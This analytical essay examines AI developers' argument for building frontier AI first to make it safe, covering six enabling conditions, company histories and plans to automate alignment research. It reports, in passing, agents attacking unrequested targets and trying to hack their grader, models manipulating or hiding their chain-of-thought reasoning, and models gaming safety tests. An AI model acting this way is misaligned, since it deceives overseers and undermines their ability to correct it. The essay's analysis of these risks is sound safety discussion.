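# Building Powerful AI First to Make It Safe: What AI Developers' Plans Require

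## The argument for building first, and the six conditions it depends on

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) also warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. They argue, roughly, that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among the builders, so that they can learn how to make the technology safe, influence their competitors and use their own systems to protect everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, were both founded on this reasoning. Critics reply that acting on it increases the danger it is meant to reduce.

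In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's leaders both warned about the dangers of powerful AI and said they would keep building it. In September OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day that its human researchers did. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called AI an "alien mind" and hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). In the same month its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that humans could lose control of the future to AI, or that power could become concentrated in one person or company, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made both points in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and added that they would rather never build superintelligence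 than give up human control to get it.

Developers can fear powerful AI and still build it without contradicting themselves. Virologists grow dangerous viruses to make vaccines, and few people call them inconsistent. But their defence depends on the virus already being at large, the laboratory not leaking, and the vaccine working. The case for building AI first depends on similar conditions, and people who share the developers' fears disagree sharply about whether they are met.

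A theory of impact is an organisation's account of how its actions lead, step by step, to the result it wants. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the few developers that build them. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn; it is "full" when no human takes part. A developer's lead is how far ahead of the next developer it is in capability, measured in time. "Powerful AI" is a looser term than superintelligence, and covers any system strong enough to cause a global catastrophe or to help prevent one.

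### The six conditions

Developers seldom list the premises of their argument. It needs at least these six:

1. Powerful AI will come soon even if this developer abstains.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes the outcome better than its absence would.
3. The developer can make its systems safe at the strength at which they become useful for protection.
4. The developer will have enough time to use them, through a lead or an agreement.
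5. Those systems have uses that reduce the danger from everyone else's systems.
6. The developer will notice if condition 3 fails, and will stop.

The argument for building first is that the world faces less risk with this developer than without it. People can make this argument without claiming that building is safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the developer stays out and 15 per cent if it builds. The argument then succeeds, even though a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe is terrible.

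Condition 1 determines the figure for staying out. If nobody else would have built powerful AI for decades, the 15 per cent is compared with a figure close to zero, and the developer has created the danger it meant to manage. The condition combines a claim about speed with a claim about other builders. The fullest early statement on speed is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It relies on "scaling laws", the finding that AI systems improve predictably with more computation and data; the computation going into the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. Anthropic concluded that AI might match or exceed humans at most intellectual tasks within a decade, but acknowledged that the whole picture could be wrong. On other builders, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI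 and calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

"Undesirable" brings in a separate consideration. Amodei expects great benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction, and he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The hoped-for benefits could justify building even if condition 1 were false. But a developer who relied on them could no longer claim to be lowering the risk, and would instead be asking the public to accept a new risk for the sake of those benefits.

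Even if others will build powerful AI anyway, a newcomer may make matters worse by drawing in money and talent and by pushing its rivals to hurry. Condition 2 is that the good it does outweighs this harm. Amodei claims that Anthropic, run as he intended, would make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He also concedes that a company at the front accelerates the field. If that acceleration does more harm than the company's influence does good, a developer that wants to lower the risk should stay out, however safe its own products are.

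Condition 3 is hard to meet because the system must be strong as well as safe. A weak system may be easy to keep safe, but it protects nobody. A system able to do original alignment research, or to find and repair flaws across the world's software, could do great harm if it pursued the wrong goals or if criminals got hold of it. So the developer has to solve the safety problem by the time its systems are useful for protection, or it will have built the kind of dangerous system it feared.

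Anthropic wrote in 2023 that no one yet knew how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It compared this to chess, where a novice can hardly see a grandmaster's bad moves. More than three years later, OpenAI reported that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. Amodei is more hopeful and thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. In his view, the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Much of the disagreement over building first is about whether he is right.

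Condition 4 concerns time. A developer with a safe and useful system can still achieve little if a careless rival releases a dangerous one a week later. The time can come from a lead, which the developer uses for safety work while its rivals catch up, or from an agreement under which everyone slows down. OpenAI and Anthropic both now ask for such an agreement. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers held to comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that cautious developers are no longer at a disadvantage. Amodei wants industry and democratic governments to govern the pace of development together. Neither company seems to expect its own lead to give it enough time.

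Condition 5 is easy to overlook, but a safe system in one company's data centre does not by itself reduce the danger from an unsafe system in another's. The safe system has to lead to a defence against the unsafe one, a safety technique that the other company adopts, a discovery that makes alignment easier for everyone, or some way of preventing the unsafe system from running. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI "that's built carelessly or used maliciously". If no such use exists, the careful developer has added another powerful system to the world without reducing the danger from the others.

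The last condition, the emergency brake, is that the developer must see when its methods are failing and then act. Without condition 6, a failure of condition 3 would make the careful developer the cause of the catastrophe. In 2023, Anthropic described a "pessimistic" scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable. It said its role would then be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It also said that such a world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, and OpenAI's preference for no superintelligence over an uncontrolled one amounts to a similar promise.

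Conditions 1 and 6 are also in tension. If a developer started building because others would do so anyway, those others will still be building if its own safety work fails. Its reason for starting is then also a reason to continue, since stopping would leave the lead to people it considers less careful. Stopping averts a catastrophe only if the others also stop or turn out to have better methods. Anthropic's plan in 2023 was to sound the alarm with evidence good enough to move governments and competitors. That evidence would have to be stronger than what would persuade Anthropic's own staff.

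The argument requires all six conditions to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, all six would be true together only about a quarter of the time. They are not independent, and some of the connections between them strengthen the developers' case. For example, more time under condition 4 gives researchers longer to meet condition 3 and a better chance of noticing if they have not met it. If a condition fails, this argument no longer gives a reason to build, but the failure does not always show that building does harm.

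### Where the argument came from

The idea is older than either company. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build a self-improving AI. At first the founders wanted to build it as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Around 2003 they dropped that assumption and turned to alignment. They thought someone had to build a "Friendly AI", whose goals would stay humane as it improved itself, and they still planned to do it themselves. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and softened its mission to building such an AI only if that proved necessary. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt.

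OpenAI began with a shorter version of the same argument. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and in that case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit. Musk replied that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

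The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In its answer to his complaint, OpenAI (2025) did not dispute the quotation; it referred the court to the email for its "complete and accurate contents" and denied the rest of Musk's account. The version in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reads "If it's going to happen anyway", and the word "anyway", which the complaint leaves out, expresses condition 1. A month after the email, Altman proposed a mission to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed. Musk gave a more personal explanation of why OpenAI exists when he testified in 2026 that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, as Fortune (2026) reported.

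OpenAI launched in December 2015. It later stated condition 2 in its Charter, writing that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address the effects of general AI on society effectively.

In 2021 Amodei and a group of colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Several of them had worked out the scaling laws in 2019, and the team had led the training of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI launched in 2020. Amodei recalls a "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all, and says that he came to reject the picture of AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the builders' choices change the odds. Unlike the early Singularity Institute, Anthropic also argued that researchers cannot settle safety by reasoning alone, and have to study the largest models to learn how they fail. OpenAI had itself been founded less than six years earlier as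 an alternative to Google. Each new company added to the number of builders that makes condition 1 true.

### Four versions of the plan

Developers who accept the argument differ over what the AI is for. In one version, the developer studies frontier models to learn how they go wrong, publishes what it learns, and sets an example that leads others to match its practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". This version depends most on condition 2. In another, the AI does the alignment research itself. This version depends almost entirely on condition 3, because the researchers must trust the AI's work before they have finished making AI trustworthy.

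A more drastic version uses a lead to carry out a "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from deploying catastrophic AI. It requires a long enough lead and an act that would work. The remaining version uses AI for widespread defence, such as fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them, and depends on the defences spreading faster than the dangerous systems.

The plans differ in how far ahead the developer must be. Altman's June 2015 plan was literally to be first. Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", though he grants that the strategy works better for the company in front.

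In practice, developers combine these versions of the argument. Amodei's essay combines influence over competitors with the use of AI for defence. OpenAI's founders also mixed versions from the start. They wanted to build general AI before Google did, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a March 2016 exchange in which Brockman proposed telling a magazine that many agents of roughly equal ability could restrain a single bad one.

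## Staying at the frontier to study AI and influence other developers

Anthropic says it works with the most capable models because it needs them to find out how AI goes wrong, and because having them gives it influence over how other companies build theirs. Either reason could hold without the other, since a company could discover how to make AI safe even if nobody imitated it, or push its rivals toward better practices without making any discoveries.

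### Why safety research might need frontier models

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic starts from the view that researchers make little progress without close contact with the thing they study. People who reason about AI in the abstract may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. For example, theorists long suspected that neural networks would get stuck on mediocre solutions during training. The networks learned anyway, but researchers were surprised to find that tiny changes to an input can fool them.

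That is an argument for experiments, and small models are cheap to experiment on. Anthropic grants this and gives four reasons why small models are not enough:

- Many of the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level. A model that cannot plan cannot plan to deceive its overseers.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers by a written set of principles. In debate, models argue opposing sides so that a judge can spot the flaws. Small models do neither well enough to test the method.
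- The models that worry Anthropic are future ones, so researchers need to know how safety methods and model behaviour change with size.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to prove it, and Anthropic expects that only large models can supply the proof.

Events have supported the first reason most. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the program that graded them. The models of 2023, he writes, could not act coherently in the world at all, so nobody could have studied such a swarm then. The third reason is weaker because it calls for a series of models of different sizes, and even a researcher who has the largest one must extrapolate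 to the next.

Anthropic also does some safety research on small models by choice. In 2023, it planned to train tendencies such as deception into models too weak to do harm, and to measure how those tendencies vary with scale. It said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm. Its early success in interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into steps that humans can follow, came on small language models. Some of its team had used the approach on vision models before Anthropic existed.

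Nate Soares of MIRI and Amodei disagree about how much researchers could have learned from the weaker models. Soares thought in 2023 that if capabilities had stopped advancing then, researchers would still have had many years' worth of alignment work to do. Amodei compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" and believes that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

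The research argument was a reason to build stronger models while the available ones were too weak to show the problems that matter. If Amodei is right that researchers have not had time to learn what they could from current models, the argument now supports studying those models for longer before building stronger ones. Amodei accepts this and now asks the whole industry to slow down.

### What Anthropic would do in three scenarios

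Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not know how hard it would be to make powerful AI safe. It described three scenarios and a role for itself in each.

In the optimistic scenario, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. The main dangers are then deliberate misuse, disruption from automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic admits that its own work would matter less in this scenario, because catastrophic accidents would be unlikely whatever it did. It might help policymakers instead.

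In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible but enough scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic's job would be to identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems, and spread those methods to other developers. Researchers could make progress at the easier end of this range by refining methods such as Constitutional AI, while interpretability might be their most promising approach at the harder end.

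In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's role is to prove this and sound the alarm. In a "near-pessimistic" variant, the world would halt AI progress while it focused on safety research.

Anthropic's research is most valuable in the intermediate scenario, as the company says. If safety is easy, a less careful developer would probably have achieved it too. If safety is impossible, Anthropic's techniques won't help, and its presence at the frontier does good only if others heed its warning in time. Its own models will also have brought the danger closer. The plan's value therefore depends heavily on how likely the intermediate scenario is, and Anthropic gave no probability for it.

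It may also be hard to tell the scenarios apart. Suppose a model passes every safety test, including traps that tempt it to misbehave. It may be well aligned, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. The same result would fit a very optimistic scenario and one of the most pessimistic. Anthropic thinks that interpretability might distinguish these cases, because it examines the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and that other methods have almost no chance of doing so.

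Anthropic's strict 2023 rule for this uncertainty was to act as if it might still be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted less caution. In November 2026, Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic came to believe safe AI was impossible, which shifts the burden to those who want to stop.

### Whether the research requires training and selling models

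Anthropic argues that it must develop its own systems because studying frontier models takes more than sending them questions and reading the answers, which outside researchers can already do. Interpretability researchers have to see inside the model, and researchers who want to test a new training method have to change its parameters.

That conclusion goes further than the premise supports. The research requires a model's parameters and the computers to run it, and another developer could provide both. Amodei himself now wants every frontier company to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with employee-like access who would examine the training process as well as the finished model. A safety institute with that access could do much of the research Anthropic describes without training any models.

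But a company that grants outside researchers access to its models can also withdraw it, perhaps just when their findings become embarrassing. Those researchers also do not decide how the company trains its next model. Anthropic wrote that research is not enough, and that the world also needs an organisation that knows how to get new safety methods into real systems quickly. This is a better argument for training models in-house than the technical one about access.

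A developer can study its models without selling them, as Anthropic did at first. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. When Anthropic posted its essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, a reader asked why it released its models publicly, since this seemed only to feed an arms race. The reader thought Anthropic should say so if the reason was money. Another commenter recalled that Claude's first limited release came about a month before an investment from Google and two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, which the commenter called Anthropic's biggest funder.

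Money is the obvious reason, though the timing doesn't prove it. In 2023, Anthropic expected that the computation used to train the largest models might grow a thousandfold in five years, which few donors could pay for. A lab that wants to stay near the frontier therefore needs customers or very patient investors, and each company that finds customers helps pay to advance the frontier. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up dangerous technology, but acknowledged that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Partly to avoid speeding up the technology, it generally did not publish research that only made models more capable.

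### How one company's example could spread

Amodei's "race to the top" is meant to work through competition. A developer adopts a safety practice and announces it. Some job candidates choose that developer because of the practice, and some customers and journalists notice. Rivals do not want to lose good people, so they adopt the practice too. By then legislators can see several companies following it, and the industry will find it hard to argue that a law requiring it would be unworkable.

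Amodei says he has seen the recruiting step happen. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few do, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in it "almost without fail". He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised.

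Rivals can also adopt a safety technique once Anthropic has published it, and detailed public reports on risk can help society oversee the industry. Amodei cites the embedded evaluators as an example of the last step, from practice to rule. Anthropic committed to having them in September 2026, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then recommended similar steps for the industry. The order of events fits his account but does not show that Anthropic's commitment led to the recommendation.

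The mechanism is plausible in a field where a few sought-after researchers can choose their employer. It should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost little to copy, such as publishing a risk report. It should work less well for holding back a finished model, because a rival that doesn't do the same may lose a few recruits but gains the customers who would have bought the delayed product. Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and his call for legislation suggests that he does not expect example alone to slow the field down.

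A rival's interest in a practice also doesn't prove that recruits care about it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that its rivals join both. If even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate, as he believes, the race to superintelligence speeds up while safety standards improve but remain too low.

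Amodei denies that this is a race to build safe AI first, but he admits to a tension, because leading gives a company more influence over its rivals and also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. The argument therefore supports being close enough to the front that rivals compete with the company for staff and customers. To justify taking the lead, Anthropic would have to show that the extra influence outweighs the extra speed, and Amodei offers only his judgement that the company's record "validates the overall strategy".

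### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI made a different argument for putting models on the market. In 2023 Altman published the company's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. Like Anthropic, he said the best safety work came from working with the most capable models. He also argued that releasing a series of steadily stronger systems would give people and institutions time to understand them, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes were still fairly low. The company would find its mistakes in weaker systems, and humanity would be less likely to have only one chance to get things right.

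Soares, who had commented on a draft, did not think that releasing weak systems would help with the problems he expected, because he thought AI's abilities would at some point jump sharply whatever OpenAI released beforehand. Researchers could also learn from existing systems by studying how they work inside, without selling them. He suspected that gradual release was partly a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of making models more capable.

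They disagree about whether weaker systems give useful warning of what stronger ones will do. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for Altman's side. It revealed serious misbehaviour in agents that were not yet able to cause a catastrophe, and it helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down. But it happened while the agents' performance was being graded, so OpenAI could have had this warning without selling anything. One early warning also does not show that there will be one before every danger.

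Altman also wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous release if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, such as if releases were accelerating an unsafe race. By November 2026 the company was asking for limits on development itself. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* reports that Pachocki proposed, and Altman supported, common capability limits based partly on how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would promise not to exceed these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

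### Safe Superintelligence's decision to sell nothing

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, made the opposite choice in June 2024, when he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing before it. SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product", and says its business model protects safety work from short-term commercial pressure. SSI still plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

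By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure about going straight to superintelligence. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether that was still the plan, he answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of the market's "rat race", which forces companies to make difficult trade-offs. But he now thought that superintelligence might take a long time to arrive, and that it would be valuable for the world to see powerful AI before then. He said people find it hard to imagine future AI from reading an essay about it, but don't have to imagine a working system. He predicted that as AI came to feel powerful, competitors would work together on safety and governments would want to act. A year later both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for common limits.

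Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable mostly because people used them, noticed the failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason why AI should be different. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. He pictures the first superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it, so some trial and error would take place in the world. That brings him closer to Altman's position than SSI's slogan suggests. They still differ over how powerful the first released system should be, and a mistake by a superintelligent beginner could do far more harm than a mistake by an early chatbot.

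SSI also tests whether a laboratory can pay for this kind of research without customers. Sutskever told Patel that it had raised $3 billion. Rivals had raised far more, but he thought the gap in resources for research was smaller than it looked, because they use much of their computing power to serve customers and put much of their research effort into product features. He said SSI had enough to show that its ideas were right. Patel pointed out that companies like OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments, apart from the cost of serving customers. Sutskever answered that these companies split their computing power among many more lines of work.

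Eight months later, in July 2026, SSI announced that an investment from the chip maker Nvidia would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI still had no product and no revenue. Nvidia says it invested after getting rare access to SSI's closely guarded research. Singh, citing The Economist in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts the investment at $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $8 billion. So investors will fund substantial research at a company with no sales, at least when a famous scientist leads it and the investor makes the chips it will use.

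It is less clear that they will wait indefinitely. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close, but in October SSI's website still listed a safe superintelligence as its only product. Until SSI releases something, outsiders cannot check whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities, and rivals have no SSI practices to copy. SSI avoids some of the commercial pressure that Anthropic accepts in the hope of gaining influence, but it also gives up most of that influence.

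### What the position assumes

Staying at the frontier for research and influence does not require a superhuman system. Researchers can study the models they have, and a rival can copy a good practice without any help from AI. The position does assume:

- **Money.** The developer must be able to afford each new generation of models without letting its funders set the pace. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its shareholders now have a stake in its growth too.
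- **Talent.** Enough good researchers must care how a company builds AI, and be free to choose where they work.
- **Near-frontier models.** The developer needs full access to models strong enough to show the dangers that matter. It does not need to be first.
- **Rivals who respond to example.** They must copy the practices that cost them sales as well as the cheap ones, or somebody must compel them.
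- **A government able to act on warnings.** In the pessimistic scenario nearly everything depends on this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who answered Amodei's November essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one. Some legislators already want to go further than Anthropic asks, but the alarm would have to move a majority of them, and probably other countries' governments as well.

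## Using AI to do the alignment research

Few people have the skills to do research on frontier models. If AI starts to improve AI, capabilities could advance faster than any human team can work out how to make them safe. OpenAI therefore wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research, with humans directing or checking the work. Anthropic is exploring the same idea, and in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) it asks whether its language models could help to align themselves.

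### The plan, step by step

A developer following this plan would:

1. train an AI system about as able as a good alignment researcher;
2. check it well enough to trust its alignment work;
3. run many copies of it at once;
4. use their results to align a more capable successor;
5. give the successor the next round of research, and repeat;
6. at some point stop checking each step and let the systems carry on, which is the handover.

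Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed most of this in 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. The title borrows a start-up term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike thought people might never be clever enough to solve alignment completely, but might manage to build an AI that could continue the work. He also thought that judging an idea is much easier than having one. An AI could propose a million ideas, and people would only have to recognise the good ones, perhaps with AI help. If they can't, he argued, they won't recognise a good idea from a human either.

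A researcher who replied to the post agreed that getting good alignment work out of early AI systems mattered about as much as doing the work by hand, but saw "tons of ways" delegation could fail. The researcher thought the best argument for humans continuing to do alignment research was that it might teach them how to automate it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, defends the plan by comparing it with having humans work out on their own how to align a superintelligence. Anyone who could do that could also align a system of roughly human ability and then use its help. So the plan is at least as feasible as the humans-only route, and it might succeed where humans alone would fail. Carlsmith accepts that both routes might fail.

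His comparison is about difficulty, but the routes also differ in danger. Trying and failing to align a superintelligence on paper harms nobody, while people who train a capable AI researcher and wrongly trust it may pass its errors on to every successor.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Sutskever, to carry out the plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described the goal as "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company would scale up with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

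OpenAI also explained how the team would decide whether to trust its AI researcher. During training, other AI systems would help people judge work too hard for them to assess alone, a method called scalable oversight. The team would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods caught them.

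Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* sets a more modest aim for early AGI systems. Even if a developer can't guarantee that a model is aligned, it could still catch and correct misalignment, as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. This works only while people can still correct the model.

The Superalignment team, which had about 25 people, lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining members. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who told him that OpenAI never gave it anything close to the promised computing power and routinely refused its requests for more. One said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, so the company could have left most of it until the fourth year. Kahn's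 sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The team's collapse is poor evidence about whether the plan could work technically, because the team never had the resources to try its more ambitious ideas. It is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities, since by these accounts the research lost out within months even though OpenAI had called it critical and made a numerical commitment to it. Carlsmith lists a shortage of computing power, money and staff among the serious ways the plan could fail even if the AI researcher works.

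### The research intern and "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI now has a schedule for the plan. It announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment.

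OpenAI's goal has widened since 2023. Superalignment set out to build an alignment researcher, while the 2028 system is supposed to advance AI in general. OpenAI says the system "can also be" an alignment researcher, and gives help with alignment as one of its reasons for building it. The company also admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

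On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist explained in *An Alien Mind* why he thinks the company needs such a system (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that developers grow AI more than they design it, so they cannot assume it will apply human values as a person would in situations unlike its training. He wants models to keep those values whether or not they believe people are watching. But researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will generalise from its training, and Pachocki doubts they will find one soon "without the help of more powerful AI".

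Until they have a theory, they have to watch what models do. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise.
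- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

He hopes to improve the method, partly by training monitors that look directly inside the network, but he expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress.

OpenAI may need stronger AI to find out whether stronger AI is safe, while its best way of checking its current AI is getting worse. Pachocki proposes both directing automated research at alignment and monitoring, and coordinating with others to slow development where confidence is too low.

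He also thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other people's AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, since the remedy for powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument is not circular if conditions 1 and 3 hold.

### How capable the AI researcher must be, and how capable it is

Under Carlsmith's definition, the AI must be able to do every kind of thinking that alignment research requires, safely and at least as well as the best human researchers. This is more exact than "roughly human-level", which could describe anyone from a promising student to the leader of a field. The AI does not have to be smarter than the best researchers, because it can work faster than they do and in many copies. It must still do every task, including choosing which questions are worth asking and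 noticing when a line of work is going nowhere, because any task it can't do has to wait for a person.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes "pipeline automation", in which AI runs a process that humans have designed, from "research automation", in which AI also supplies the ideas. Its author thought that existing systems could already run many safety pipelines, but was much more sceptical that they could do the research.

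OpenAI's figures for 2026 fit that distinction. Its researchers delegate much of their coding, troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents produce. In the six months before OpenAI published the figures, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a small nudge or a rescue, and the figure excludes tasks the agents failed. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded.

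AI agents' success rates vary widely by task. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that its coding agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI's best-known figure, 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, measures how long the agents run, not what they achieve. Three agents running all day might produce good research or only dead ends. The growth is still striking, because before June 2026 the agents ran for less total time than the humans worked. OpenAI believes that the agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research, but warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with such measures, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' time and become the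 bottleneck.

So the intern is well short of Carlsmith's standard, because it needs people to define its tasks and often to help it finish them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI systems have had some success with narrower alignment work, but those systems were working on failures that public benchmarks already measure.

According to Lermen (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. Lermen also cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Using AI to do alignment research would require a very similar ability.

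### Carlsmith's window

In 2025 Carlsmith argued for a project he called "AI for AI safety", which would put as much AI labour as possible into improving the world's ability to handle the alignment problem. The project needs a period when AI systems can help greatly with safety but cannot yet overpower the people overseeing them, so people can use the systems and still correct them.

Carlsmith argues that there will be such a window. An AI able to take control from humans could probably also do alignment research as well as top human experts, and it would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually. So somebody would probably have had systems good enough to do the research for at least some period before humans lost control.

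This argument doesn't establish how long the period will last, and it could be only a few weeks if capabilities jump. The argument also assumes that an AI's abilities will rise more or less together, which Pachocki gives a reason to doubt. He writes that AI can become very dangerous without exceeding every human ability, as long as it exceeds "enough of them". Models are already becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, while OpenAI's agents do very little research planning. Hacking alone is a long way from overpowering humanity, but if systems were much better at attack than at research, the period would start later and be shorter.

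In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith described two feedback loops that affect what people can get done in the window. In the capability loop, AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI, which closes the window sooner. In the safety loop, AI speeds up alignment research and other protective work, so people achieve more before it closes. He is most frightened by scenarios in which the capability loop takes off while safety work is still limited by slow, scarce human labor.

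### An illustration: how fast is fast enough?

Suppose, with invented figures, that the window would last 12 months at today's pace of progress and that human researchers would need 24 months to do the necessary alignment work. Without AI help, they would finish half the work before the window closed.

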